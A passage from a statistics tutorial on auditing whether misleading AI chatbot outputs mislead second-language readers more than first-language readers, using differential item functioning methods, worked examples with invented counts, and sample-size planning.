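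Suppose the output about Dana shows DIF of 0.69 when readers are matched on the unassisted score. If matching on the knowledge test gives 0.60, the finding is fairly secure. If the figure drops to 0.10, the second-language readers probably knew less about leases than first-language readers with the same unassisted score, perhaps because that score was unreliable. If it rises to 1.20, the unassisted questions may have been hard to read, which hid part of the DIF. In the last two cases, the researcher should report both figures and look for a fault in the tests before attributing the DIF to the output.

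## Calculating DIF, with a worked example

Suppose 300 first-language and 300 second-language readers see the chatbot's reply about ending a lease early, then say whether Dana can leave with a month's notice. The researcher has sorted them into three bands by unassisted score, the matching variable recommended above. In the table, which uses invented counts, misled readers answered "yes", and readers who resisted gave any other answer, right or wrong.

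| Band | First-language, resisted | First-language, misled | Second-language, resisted | Second-language, misled | Resisted, first- against second-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 30 | 49 | 91 | 50% against 35% |
| Middle | 70 | 30 | 55 | 45 | 70% against 55% |
| High | 119 | 21 | 45 | 15 | 85% against 75% |
| All | 219 | 81 | 149 | 151 | 73.0% against 49.7% |

The raw gap, or impact, is 23.3 percentage points. Part of this gap exists only because 140 first-language readers are in the high band, compared with 60 second-language readers. Within the three bands, the gaps are 15, 15 and 10 points.

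### The gap in percentage points

Standardisation combines the three gaps into one by weighting each band by its number of second-language readers:

Standardised gap = (140 × 15 + 100 × 15 + 60 × 10) ÷ 300 = 14 points

If the first-language readers had the same mix of scores as the second-language readers, 63.7% of them would have resisted, compared with the 49.7% of second-language readers who did. The difference is 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 23 points. This means the item misled 42 more of the 300 second-language readers than it would have if they had responded like first-language readers in the same bands.

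Weighting by the first-language readers instead gives 12.7 points, because more of them are in the high band, where the gap is smaller. The focal group's weights are better for an audit because they average the gap over the people who may be at a disadvantage.

Dorans and Holland report that the Educational Testing Service (ETS) used standardisation to describe DIF it had detected with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure. They also discuss using standardisation to compare how often two groups choose each wrong option, so the researcher could repeat the calculation for the other errors in the lease study.

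### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure compares the odds within each band and pools the results. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, call it noniterative, which means that one pass of arithmetic gives the answer. In each band, let *A* be the number of first-language readers who resisted and *B* the number of misled ones. Let *C* and *D* be the same two numbers for second-language readers, and *T* the total in the band. Then:

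Odds ratio = sum of (*A* × *D* ÷ *T*) ÷ sum of (*B* × *C* ÷ *T*)

For the low band, *A* × *D* ÷ *T* is 30 × 91 ÷ 200 = 13.65, and *B* × *C* ÷ *T* is 30 × 49 ÷ 200 = 7.35. The full calculation is:

(13.65 + 15.75 + 8.93) ÷ (7.35 + 8.25 + 4.73) = 38.33 ÷ 20.33 = 1.89

A second-language reader's odds of giving the misled response are therefore 1.89 times those of a first-language reader in the same band. Without matching, the ratio would be 2.74. The ratios for the three bands are 1.86, 1.91 and 1.89, so a single figure summarizes them well.

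The chi-square test checks whether chance alone could produce such a difference. In the low band, 79 of the 200 readers resisted. If group made no difference, we would expect 60 × 79 ÷ 200 = 23.7 of the 60 first-language readers to resist. Instead 30 did, an excess of 6.3. The excess is 7.5 in the middle band and 4.2 in the high band, for a total of 18.

To judge that total, the researcher needs the variance of *A* in each band, which Liu and Bradley give as:

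Variance = (first-language readers × second-language readers × resisted × misled) ÷ (*T*² × (*T* − 1))

The three variances are 10.09, 11.78 and 6.23, which add up to 28.10. The continuity correction subtracts 0.5 from the 18, because counts move in whole steps while the chi-square curve is smooth:

Chi-square = (18 − 0.5)² ÷ 28.10 = 10.9

With one degree of freedom, that gives a p-value of about 0.001. The log-odds difference is 0.63 with a standard error of 0.19, so the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.31 to 2.72.

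The direction of an odds ratio is easy to read backwards. Briggs, who computes it in the free statistics program R, describes a ratio above 1 as favouring the focal group in one place and the reference group in another. On one question, 27.8% of males and 16.4% of females answered correctly and the ratio was 1.86, so a ratio above 1 favoured the reference group, males. Anyone calculating DIF should compare the output with the percentages in at least one band.

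### Is the difference large?

ETS converts the odds ratio to the scale on which it measures the difficulty of questions, called delta:

ETS value = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio) = −2.35 × 0.634 = −1.49

The minus sign means the item is harder for the focal group. ETS then places each item in one of three categories, based on the size of this value and whether chance could explain it.

| Category | Meaning | ETS value, ignoring its sign | Equivalent odds ratio |
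|---|---|---|---|
| A | Negligible DIF | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 | Between 0.65 and 1.53, or not significantly different from 1 |
| B | Moderate DIF | Neither A nor C | Neither A nor C |
| C | Large DIF | At least 1.5, and significantly above 1 | At least 1.89 or at most 0.53, and significantly beyond 1.53 or 0.65 |

The lease item belongs in B. Its value is significantly different from 0 and, in absolute value, larger than 1 but just under 1.5. If one more second-language reader in the middle band had given the misled response, the value would have been −1.53. The item would still be in B, because a value of that size, with a standard error of about 0.44, is not significantly larger than 1. Software that applies only the size limits, as Briggs's code does, would then put it in C.

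The significance requirement also has slightly different versions. With the p-value formula that Henninger and colleagues give, an item with this standard error needs an odds ratio of about 2.08 to reach category C. A software guide, *What is the information in the DIF analysis output?*, requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 1.53, which needs a ratio of about 2.21. Both versions are strict, and Zwick found that the rule for category C often misses DIF even in large samples.

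According to NAEP's *Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria*, the American national school survey sends items in category C to a committee of test developers and subject specialists, who judge whether the wording or content is unfair. Nobody has shown that the same category limits suit AI outputs. A category B result that means one lost mark on an exam could mean a wrong drug dose in a chatbot's answer, so an audit should set its own limits based on the harm and report the 14 points as well as the category.

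### Subtracting the control condition

So far, the result could come from the output or from the question about Dana. Suppose another 600 readers from the same two groups answer the question without seeing the reply, and the odds ratio among them is 1.30, again with a standard error of 0.19 for its logarithm. Subtracting the two log-odds differences gives:

Excess DIF = 0.63 − 0.26 = 0.37

Standard error = √(0.19² + 0.19²) = 0.27

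The 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 0.90, which means the output may have multiplied the odds ratio between the groups by anything from 0.86 to 2.45. The best estimate is 1.45, but the range includes 1, which would mean no change, so the study hasn't established that the output contributed to the gap.

The difference between the DIF estimates with and without the output could be chance, given their errors (p = 0.16), so these results don't show that the output causes the DIF. A hasty reader could easily conclude that it does, because DIF is in category B and highly significant with the output (p = 0.001), but in category A and not significant without it (p = 0.17). Finding out whether the output changes DIF requires testing the difference between the two estimates, and settling the question would take a much larger sample, as the next section explains.

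A recent R package, *aiDIF*, does a similar subtraction with DIF from human and AI scoring of students' work, to see whether the AI treats some groups differently from the human scorers. According to its documentation, an item can have large DIF under both kinds of scoring and a difference of zero, because the AI reproduced what the humans did. The lease study has the same structure, with the misleading output in place of the AI scorer and the control condition in place of the humans.

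The package also treats independent and paired data differently. Adding the two variances, as above, is right when different people take part in each condition. If the same people answer before and after seeing the output, their two sets of answers are usually positively correlated, and the sum overstates the uncertainty. If the two estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the example would fall from 0.27 to 0.19, and the interval would run from about 0 to 0.74.

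Using the package's option to estimate an offset would be a mistake here. The offset puts the two conditions on a common scale by assuming that most items have the same DIF in both conditions, which would hide any effect that most outputs share. A study that matches people on an unassisted score doesn't need the offset, since the score means the same thing in both conditions.

### Logistic regression

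Logistic regression gives nearly the same answer and is easier to extend. It predicts the log-odds of a misled response from the matching score *X* and the group *G*, which is 0 for first-language and 1 for second-language readers. The researcher fits three models, each adding one term to the one before:

1. log-odds = *b*₀ + *b*₁*X*
2. log-odds = *b*₀ + *b*₁*X* + *b*₂*G*
3. log-odds = *b*₀ + *b*₁*X* + *b*₂*G* + *b*₃(*X* × *G*)

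If model 2 fits significantly better than model 1, the item has uniform DIF, and *b*₂ is its size. In model 3, *b*₃ lets the group difference change with the score, so if model 3 fits significantly better than model 2, the DIF is non-uniform.

With the three bands coded as −1, 0 and 1, model 2 gives log-odds of −0.86 − 0.86*X* + 0.63*G* for the lease item. The group coefficient and its standard error are the same as before. In model 3, *b*₃ is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.24, so there is no sign of non-uniform DIF. This is weak evidence against it, though, because the confidence interval includes changes of nearly 1 log-odds, in either direction, in the group difference between the low and high bands.

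Briggs's data show why the third model is worth fitting. One mathematics question had a Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio of 1.10 (p = 0.51), which put it in category A. But a version of the regression test found strong evidence of non-uniform DIF in the same question (p = 0.0001). The Mantel-Haenszel procedure missed it because the differences between groups varied with ability and largely cancelled out when averaged.

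Some researchers test *b*₂ and *b*₃ together first, and test them separately only if the joint test is significant. Scott and colleagues cite simulations in which two separate tests sometimes performed better. Another advantage of separate tests for AI outputs is that the planned comparison, usually uniform DIF, doesn't depend on the result of the joint test.

Regression can use the exact score, while the Mantel-Haenszel procedure needs scores grouped into bands. Three bands are enough for an example but too few for a real study, because the groups can still differ in score within a band. If second-language readers scored one-tenth of a band lower than first-language readers within each band, that difference alone would add about 0.09 to the estimate. Liu and Bradley used five bands, and Briggs used ten.

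Researchers often judge the size of DIF in a regression by how much the group term increases R², roughly the share of the variation that the model explains, but the cut-offs vary widely. Scott and colleagues describe one system in which moderate DIF starts at 0.13 and another in which it starts at 0.035. In the lease example, Nagelkerke's R², a common version, increases by only about 0.02. That is negligible in both systems, even though the ETS value almost reaches the limit for large DIF. The odds ratio and the gap in percentage points are safer to report because readers can understand them.

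### Putting both conditions in one model

To estimate excess DIF, the researcher combines the 1,200 readers and adds the condition *C*, which is 1 for people who saw the misleading output and 0 for the control group:

log-odds = *b*₀ + *b*₁*X* + *b*₂*G* + *b*₃*C* + *b*₄(*G* × *C*) + *b*₅(*X* × *C*)

The coefficient *b*₄ is the excess DIF, about 0.37 in the example. The coefficient *b*₂ is the DIF in the control condition, about 0.26. Their sum, 0.63, is the DIF with the output. The researcher should also report *b*₃, which measures how much the output increases misled responses among first-language readers in the middle band.

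The last term, *b*₅, lets the effect of ability differ between conditions. Leaving it out can create false excess DIF when the groups differ in ability. If each band lowered the log-odds by 0.86 with the output but by 0.40 without it, a model with the same ability slope for both conditions would exaggerate excess DIF by roughly 0.2 in a study like this one.

### Many outputs at once

Running this regression separately for each of 20 outputs wouldn't show how much the outputs really differ, because each estimate includes its own random error. It would also treat 20 answers from one person as if they came from 20 people. A mixed model, which allows both people and items to vary, solves both problems. Liu and Bradley ran a model of this kind on the PISA mathematics answers, grouping answers by student and students by school.

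For the lease study, the mixed model starts from the equation above and adds terms that vary around zero:

log-odds = the terms above + *u* + *v* + *wC* + *dG* + *e*(*G* × *C*)

Each person has their own *u*, a general tendency to give misled responses that the unassisted score doesn't capture. Each output has its own *v*, *w*, *d* and *e*. Its question may be unusually hard (*v*), its text unusually misleading to everyone (*w*), or its question unusually hard for second-language readers (*d*). The term *e* is how far the output's excess DIF lies from the average. The coefficient *b*₄ now measures the average excess DIF across the outputs, and the standard deviation of *e* measures how much excess DIF varies between outputs.

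The model also pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. Suppose real excess DIF has an average of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.4 across outputs, and one output has an estimate of 1.2 with a standard error of 0.4. Because the real variation and the random error are equally large, the model moves the estimate halfway to the average, to about 0.79. This makes the researcher less likely to rewrite an output that looked bad mainly because of random error.

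### When the effect differs between items

The strongest evidence for letting items vary comes from medicine. In *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) studied antidepressant trials that measure the outcome with a questionnaire. The drug may affect some items, such as sleep, more than others, such as guilt. They note that the difference between the effect on an item and the average effect is equivalent to uniform DIF caused by the treatment. In an AI study, the treatment is the misleading output.

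The first simulations were of trials with 300 to 1,000 patients and questionnaires of 8 to 20 items. The average effect was 0.20 log-odds, and the item effects varied around it with a standard deviation of 0, 0.2 or 0.4. Ignoring this variation left the estimate of the average effect almost unbiased, but made its standard errors up to 50% too small. When standard errors are half the correct size, a 95% confidence interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time. If the true effect were zero, about one study in three would then report a significant effect.

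The same thing happened with real data from 5,313 patients in 24 trials. A model that assumed the same effect for all 17 items of the Hamilton depression scale estimated an average effect of −0.22, with a standard error of 0.027. When item effects could vary, the estimate was −0.20 and the standard error was 0.052. The item effects had a standard deviation of 0.18, so averaging over 17 items leaves an uncertainty of 0.18 ÷ √17, or about 0.044. Combining this with the original 0.027 gives about 0.051, close to the model's 0.052.

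More patients would have reduced only the 0.027. Similarly, if a study tests 20 AI outputs whose excess DIF has a standard deviation of 0.4, the result has an uncertainty of about 0.09 that adding readers cannot remove. Reducing it requires testing more outputs.

Whether to include that uncertainty depends on the claim. A company that wants the average for these exact 20 outputs can treat them as fixed and use the smaller standard error, but a regulator who wants to know how the system's outputs in general affect second-language readers needs the larger one. The spread also limits predictions about new items. In the antidepressant data, the effect on a similar new item could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.58, a large benefit, to 0.17, a slight worsening.

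Item features can explain some of the variation. Six of the 17 items form a shorter scale of core symptoms, and the drugs had much larger effects on those six. Whether an item belonged to the shorter scale explained half of the variation between items. In an AI study, the researcher could add a term for outputs that put the crucial exception in uncommon wording, and see how much of the variation in excess DIF it explains.

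More worrying for DIF studies, when an item's difficulty was correlated with its treatment effect, models that ignored this found interactions between the treatment and patients' characteristics that did not exist. Excess DIF is this kind of interaction. An item that nearly everyone in a group gets right or wrong provides little information about the treatment's effect on that group, so estimates for groups with different abilities depend mostly on different items. If the treatment effects on those items differ, the groups appear to respond differently. Allowing for the correlation removed the bias in the simulations but made almost no difference in the antidepressant data, where a non-significant interaction changed from −0.015 to −0.024.

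Nobody knows how much AI outputs vary in this respect. Gilbert and colleagues cite an analysis of 15 education trials that found substantial variation between test items. In one trial, a single item accounted for 40% of the overall effect. AI outputs on different subjects and in different styles could easily vary as much.

### When the effect differs between people

The mixed model has its own weakness. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, object to models that infer an unmeasured trait from people's answers and assume that a treatment shifts it equally for everyone. They tested one such model, hierarchical item response theory, on simulated data. The model estimated the effect correctly when the treatment raised everyone's trait by 2, but its estimate had what they call substantial bias when the effect varied between people and still averaged 2.

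This matters for AI outputs because some people defer to them more than others. The same objection applies to the basic models of Gilbert and colleagues, which let the treatment effect vary between items but not between people.

The simulation was a severe test, though, because the variation that Fu and Green call mild had a standard deviation of 1, as large as that of the trait itself among untreated people. Some of the bias may also come from a difference in units. The model fixes the trait's standard deviation within the treated and untreated groups at 1, while the added variation increases it to about 1.4 among treated people. That could turn a true value of 2 into about 1.6 on the model's scale. The objection is a good reason to check a mixed model, but not to abandon it.

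Adding a term *rC*, where *r* varies between readers, improves the model by letting the misleading outputs affect each reader differently. This works when each reader answers some questions with the outputs and others without them, as in the rotated design described earlier. The model still assumes that *r* follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, which may be wrong.

A simpler analysis can check the result without inferring any trait. For each reader, the researcher subtracts the percentage of misled responses without the outputs from the percentage with them. An ordinary regression that includes the unassisted score then compares the average change between the groups. Fu and Green favour such methods, which use sums of many yes-or-no answers instead of modelling each answer. In their simulations, the sum had a nearly linear relationship with the underlying trait once it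 included enough items. Because the check measures percentage points, its result can differ from the mixed model's for harmless reasons, but if the two results point in opposite directions, a report that includes either should explain the disagreement.

Their main method for combining outcomes is less suitable because it assumes that the treatment affects the answers only through one underlying trait. A misleading reply about Dana's lease directly affects the answer to one question, and a DIF study is meant to measure that direct effect.

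### Choosing a method and software

The simplest method that answers the question is usually best, because more people can check it. All the R packages in the table are free.

| Situation | Method | Software |
|---|---|---|
| One output, with enough people in each band | Mantel-Haenszel and standardisation | `mantelhaen.test` or the difR package in R; PROC FREQ in SAS for Mantel-Haenszel |
| One output with a control condition, or possible non-uniform DIF | Logistic regression | `glm` in R |
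| Many outputs that share readers | Mixed model | `glmer` in R's lme4 package |
| No clear idea which groups differ | Rasch tree | psychotree package in R |
| Questions that differ in how well they separate strong from weak readers | Full item response model | mirt or lordif packages in R |

In `glmer`, the mixed model with a varying response for each person is:

`misled ~ score*shown + group*shown + (1 + shown | person) + (1 + group*shown | output)`

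Here `shown` is the condition *C*. With only 20 outputs, the program may not be able to estimate every term, so the researcher should decide beforehand which to drop. The terms for `person` and for excess DIF should be dropped last.

A Rasch tree searches characteristics such as age and occupation for the split at which item difficulties differ most, then repeats the search within each part. It finds more groups as the sample grows. Henninger and colleagues drew two samples from the same online quiz, and the tree found two groups among 500 people but seven among 5,000. Their improved version stops splitting when every item is in ETS category A. A tree can suggest groups to study, which should then be tested on a new sample.

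SIBTEST, the simultaneous item bias test, compares the groups' percentages after correcting the matching scores for measurement error. This correction is useful when the unassisted test is short and the groups differ in ability. SIBTEST can also test several outputs together. Crossing SIBTEST tests for DIF that reverses direction. Both methods need a set of matching questions without DIF, and the unassisted questions can serve as that set. Scott found that ATFIND, a program for choosing such a set automatically, did not work well. The difR and mirt packages include SIBTEST.

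A full item response model estimates each person's ability and each question's properties together. It needs more people and stronger assumptions, and the researcher must put both groups on one scale, or a real difference in ability will look like DIF. The lordif package does this by alternating between estimating ability and testing for DIF. In Briggs's data, it flagged five of 31 mathematics questions, while Mantel-Haenszel with the size limit flagged three. After lordif allowed for DIF in those five, the average male lead fell from 0.14 to 0.09 standard deviations. But lordif matches people on the items under test, so for AI outputs the researcher should use mirt and specify the unassisted questions as anchor items.

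Estimating ability and DIF in one model is safer than calculating an ability score first and then treating it as exact. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) finds that studies without random assignment are likely to get biased effects and misleading uncertainty intervals when they adjust for a trait that can't be measured directly by using total scores, item response estimates or raw answers. It recommends modeling the trait, the group and the outcome together. The paper is about treatment effects rather than DIF, but comparisons of language groups face the same problem because first language can't be randomly assigned. A joint model is worth the extra work when the unassisted test is short, but the simpler methods should give similar answers when the test is long and reliable.

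## Sample size and statistical power

The lease study had 600 readers in each condition, but its results didn't show whether the output widened the gap between the groups. If the true excess DIF is 0.37, a study of that size has only about a 28% chance of detecting it. This probability is the study's power to detect a difference of that size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level.

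Low power also distorts statistically significant results. In the lease study, an estimate of excess DIF against second-language readers is significant only if it exceeds about 0.53. If the true value is 0.37, any such estimate overstates it by at least 40%.

### How many readers the lease study needs

To reach 80% power at the 5% level, the true difference has to be 2.80 times the standard error of its estimate. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, the usual cut-off for significance, and 0.84, which is added because an estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value only 20% of the time.

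The DIF with the output is 0.634 before rounding, so the standard error has to be 0.634 ÷ 2.80 = 0.226. With 600 readers it was 0.189. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of readers:

Readers needed = 600 × (0.189 ÷ 0.226)² ≈ 420 in all

For the excess DIF of 0.372, the standard error has to be 0.133, and with 600 readers in each condition it was 0.268:

Readers needed = 600 × (0.268 ÷ 0.133)² ≈ 2,400 in each condition

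The two conditions together require 4,800 readers, more than eleven times as many as estimating the DIF alone. The smaller effect multiplies the required number by 2.9. Subtracting one uncertain estimate from another doubles it, and needing a second set of readers for the other condition doubles it again.

Testing 20 outputs requires even more readers. If none of the outputs had DIF and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here. The cut-off for significance rises from 1.96 to 3.02, so the true difference has to be 3.86 standard errors instead of 2.80. This requires (3.86 ÷ 2.80)², or about 1.9, times as many readers.

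| Target | One output | 20 outputs with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| DIF of 0.63 | 420 in all | 790 in all |
| Excess DIF of 0.37 | 2,400 in each condition | 4,600 in each condition |

The same people can read all 20 outputs, so researchers don't have to recruit 790 new readers for each one. Increasing the number of outputs from 20 to 100 would raise the required number of readers only from 790 to about 1,000, but few people would answer 100 questions about leases.

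These figures assume the same mix of groups and scores as in the example, and the same share of misled readers at each score. They also treat 0.63 as the true DIF, although the 95% interval ran from 0.27 to 1.00. If the true DIF were 0.27, the study would need about 2,300 readers instead of 420. A researcher should therefore plan for the smallest DIF that would matter to users rather than the estimate from an earlier study.

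### What changes the number

The table shows how many readers the study would need if one feature of the example changed, assuming one output and no control condition.

| Change to the example | Readers needed in all |
|---|---|
| None | 420 |
| DIF of 0.43, the ETS limit for moderate DIF, instead of 0.63 | 930 |
| Second-language readers make up 10% of the sample instead of half | 1,030 |
| The output misleads 5% of first-language readers instead of 27% | 1,300 |
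| The output misleads 1% of first-language readers | 5,900 |
| The groups' scores overlap less | 630 |

The size of the smaller group matters most because that group's results are less certain. A sample of 1,030 readers would include only about 103 second-language readers. Adding more first-language readers would help a little, but the study would still need about 85 second-language readers however many it added.

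Errors that rarely mislead readers require large samples because the information comes from the few readers who are misled. Scott and colleagues cite simulations showing that questionnaire items likewise have less power to reveal DIF when nearly everyone answers them alike. This is a problem for testing AI outputs because an error about a drug dose could be serious even if it misled one reader in a hundred.

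In the example, 70% of the low band are second-language readers and 70% of the high band are first-language readers. In the last row of the table, both figures are 90%, so each band has few people from one group to compare with the many from the other. Novices and experts will usually overlap less than language groups do, so a study of them needs more people for the same power.

### Sample sizes in exam and questionnaire research

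Scott and colleagues suggest at least 200 people per group for DIF analyses with logistic regression, and report that 100 per group can be acceptable when the answers aren't heavily skewed. At the lease example's proportions, 200 per group gives 78% power to detect DIF of 0.63, which is almost large on the ETS scale, but only 45% power to detect DIF at the lower limit of moderate. With 100 per group, the power to detect DIF of 0.63 falls to about 50%. The rule is reasonable for finding badly faulty items, but it wasn't meant for excess DIF. With 200 per group in each condition, the power to detect excess DIF of 0.37 is 20%.

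Zwick concluded that ETS could probably relax its minimum sample sizes if it adopted better rules for flagging items, and that combining data from several test sittings would make DIF analysis possible in more cases. An audit could also combine results from repeated rounds, provided the outputs and questions stay the same.

*Differential Item Functioning DIF Sample Size Nomogram* provides a planning chart that gives the smallest DIF estimate that would be significant for any two group sizes. It assumes a standard deviation of 1.88 on the log-odds scale, so with 200 people per group the figure is 1.96 × 1.88 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.37. A true DIF of exactly that size would produce a significant result only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the cut-off as above it. For 80% power, the true DIF has to be about 1.43 times the chart's figure.

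*Effect of Unequal Sample Sizes on the Power of DIF Detection* (Awuor, 2008) simulated a 50-item test in which three items had DIF. The table shows how often SIBTEST, which corrects for measurement error in the matching score, detected moderate DIF in the item of average difficulty.

| Reference group | Focal group the same size | Focal group half the size | Focal group one-tenth the size |
|---|---|---|---|
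| 1,000 | 100% | 97% | 70% |
| 500 | 95% | 83% | 28% |
| 250 | 65% | 56% | 44% |

Two groups of 500 gave 95% power, while 1,000 people against 100 gave only 70%, even though the total sample was larger. On an easy item, power was just 14% with 1,000 against 100. It was 44% with 250 against 25, but this doesn't show better detection, because SIBTEST also flagged 12.5% of the items without DIF at that size. The program drops any score level with fewer than two people, which left little data to analyze with a focal group of 25.

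In Awuor's simulation, power for a hard item rose from 62% to 80% when the focal group shrank from 500 to 250. This shouldn't happen, so not every figure in the simulation is believable. The broad pattern is still convincing because it follows from the arithmetic and because *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty*, a later simulation study, also found that unequal groups lowered detection rates for every method tested.

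Awuor recommends that SIBTEST users keep the focal group at least half the size of the reference group, by drawing a smaller sample from the reference group if necessary. But discarding first-language readers loses information. Awuor also found that the Mantel-Haenszel procedure controlled false alarms better when the groups were unequal in size, so switching to it seems better than discarding readers.

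The newer causal tests need even larger samples. In simulations by Suk and Lyu, with ability estimated from 60 anchor items, one version of their test had 47% power with 1,000 people, 79% with 2,000 and 97% with 4,000. Those figures apply to the effect they simulated, but they suggest a few hundred readers won't be enough to establish why an output has DIF.

### Testing many outputs without losing too much power

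The Bonferroni correction is strict because it limits the chance of even one false alarm among all the tests. Holm's procedure gives the same protection and is slightly less strict. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged outputs that are false alarms.

Suppose the five smallest p-values among 20 outputs are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.030. Bonferroni compares each with 0.0025 and flags only the first. Holm also flags only the first. Benjamini-Hochberg compares the smallest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, then 0.0075, 0.010 and so on. It flags every output up to the last one that passes, which here means the first four.

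Kim (2010, *Controlling Type 1 Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning*) tested all three corrections with four DIF methods in 36 simulated conditions and found that they controlled false alarms effectively. The choice among them depends on what happens after an output is flagged. If a developer only looks again at the four outputs, an occasional false alarm does little harm, and Benjamini-Hochberg is the better choice. A regulator who intends to fine a company over one particular output should want the stricter standard.

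Making no correction for multiple testing is hard to defend. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report on exam items, points out that when a test flags only about 5% of items, many of the flags could be false. Checking 20 outputs for uniform and non-uniform DIF by language, age and education takes 120 tests, and about six would be significant at the 5% level even if there were no DIF. The simplest protection is to choose the 20 main comparisons before collecting the data, and to treat results from the other 100 as suggestions for a later study.

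### Pooling outputs

Statistical power increases much more if researchers estimate the average excess DIF of outputs that share a feature, such as uncommon wording, instead of testing each output separately.

Suppose the true average is 0.37 and the values for individual outputs vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 20 outputs, a study would need about 450 readers, half with the outputs and half without, to have 80% power to detect the average if every reader answered every question. With a single output, it would need 4,800. The figure of 450 is somewhat optimistic because it treats one person's answers as independent after accounting for the unassisted score. If readers differed in deference as much as they did in the beer-review experiment that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, power would fall to about 72%.

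The number of outputs can matter more than the number of readers. With 10 outputs, the same power would take about 2,600 readers per condition. With five, no number of readers would be enough, because five outputs are too small a sample of the system's writing. Even if those five were measured perfectly, the chance of a significant average would be only about 55%. This limit applies only to claims about such outputs in general.

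Pooling outputs doesn't show which one is worst, and the average difference between groups can be near zero if some outputs mislead one group more and some mislead the other more. The pooled outputs therefore need to share a feature that the researchers specified in advance.

No simple formula gives the power of a mixed model with varying readers and outputs, so researchers usually estimate it by simulation. They choose a true excess DIF and plausible values for everything else, generate artificial answers for a given number of readers, and run the planned analysis. They repeat this a thousand times, and the share of significant results is the estimated power. *Sample size planning for complex study designs*, a tutorial for the R package mlpwr, shows how to automate the search for a suitable sample size. One of its examples is a DIF study of whether some items on a scientific reasoning test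 are easier for physics graduates than for biology graduates, or the reverse.

### Shrinking the estimates

Empirical Bayes is a compromise between testing outputs separately and pooling them. It uses the spread of results across all the outputs to improve the estimate for each. Zwick, Thayer and Lewis (1997), in *An Investigation of the Validity of an Empirical Bayes Approach*, applied it to the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, assuming that both the true DIF values and the errors in measuring them are normally distributed.

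In the earlier mixed-model example, an output's estimated excess DIF moved from 1.2 to about 0.79, toward the average of 0.37. The same calculation gives the new estimate a standard deviation of 0.28, so there is about a 70% chance that the output's true excess DIF is above 0.64, the ETS limit for large DIF. For a developer with time to rewrite three outputs, such probabilities are more helpful in choosing them than a list of p-values below 0.05.

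Shrinkage tends to understate a real outlier. If the output's true excess DIF were 1.2, its shrunken estimate would average 0.79. The group pairwise penalty study shows a related problem for small groups. Their results were so uncertain that the methods tended to pull them towards those of other groups, which can hide the difference an audit is meant to find. The researcher should report the original estimates beside the shrunken ones.

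### Getting more from each reader

The before-and-after design needs far fewer readers than separate groups do, but answering first may change how people respond to the output. If the two DIF estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the design needs about 1,200 people answering twice, instead of 4,800 in separate groups. Nobody knows the correlation for AI outputs, so a pilot study would have to estimate it.

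Graded answers also give more information than yes-or-no answers. *The Effect of Small Sample Size on Measurement Equivalence of Psychometric Questionnaires*, a simulation study, found that 400 people in the reference group and 100 in the focal group were enough to detect uniform DIF in items with three ordered answers. For items with five or seven, 200 and 100 were enough. A lease study could ask readers to rate how sure they are that Dana can leave on a five-point scale. But groups may differ in how readily they choose the ends of a scale, which would look like DIF, and it is less clear which answers show that a reader was misled.

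A researcher with enough money can oversample the focal group. If one in ten members of an online panel is a second-language reader, the researcher can recruit them until they make up half the sample. If each second-language reader costs four times as much to recruit as a first-language reader, the cheapest design has two first-language readers for every second-language reader. About 315 first-language and 158 second-language readers give the same power as 210 of each, and cost 10% less. Because an oversampled group is larger in the study than in the user population, overall rates need reweighting. The extra readers should also resemble the system's real users. Students from one language school are easy to recruit, but they may know much less about leases than other second-language readers, or read English much better.

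### Groups defined by two traits

An output might be especially misleading to novices who are also second-language readers. If 30% of users are novices and 30% are second-language readers, and the two traits are unrelated, only 9% are both. A sample of 600 would include 54 of them.

The claim that AI outputs especially mislead novice second-language readers can mean that their total DIF is large, or that it exceeds the sum of the separate effects of being a novice and being a second-language reader. Suppose being a second-language reader adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a misled response and being a novice adds 0.4. If the effects simply add, novice second-language readers have DIF of 0.9 against experienced first-language readers. *A Novel Method for Detecting Intersectional DIF* (Ren, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "intersectional DIF" only for DIF beyond that sum. An audit meant to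 find who is worst off should report the 0.9. Any DIF beyond the sum matters for finding the cause, for example if an explanation defines a legal term only with an idiom, which could mislead readers who know neither.

The remainder is very hard to detect because estimating it requires comparing four groups instead of two. Even if the four groups are equally large, it takes about four times as many readers to find an effect of the same size. For an excess DIF of 0.37, that would be almost 20,000 readers.

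An and Kim (2025), in *Beg to DIFfer*, describe two further problems that arise when the groups in different tests overlap. They simulated 1,000 people taking a 20-item exam, with two income levels and three racial groups. They then ran Mantel-Haenszel tests on one item, comparing high-income with low-income examinees, White with Black examinees, and high-income White with low-income Black examinees. Many of the same people appeared in all three tests, so false alarms tended to occur together. The Bonferroni correction treats the tests almost as if they were independent, so it kept the false-alarm rate further below 5% than necessary, which reduced power. This loss of power grew as race and income coincided more closely.

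Overlap between groups can also cause false alarms. When an item had DIF by income only, the test for DIF by race flagged it too often if most high-income examinees were of one race. Similarly, if most novices in a lease study were second-language readers, a sentence that was hard only for second-language readers would seem to mislead novices.

An and Kim's solution is a parametric bootstrap, which replaces the standard cut-off with one made for the data at hand:

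1. Fit a model of the item that assumes no DIF.
2. Use the model to generate new answers to that item, leaving each person's groups and other answers unchanged.
3. Run all three tests on the artificial data and keep the smallest p-value.
4. Repeat many times, and see how often the artificial minimum is smaller than the real p-value.

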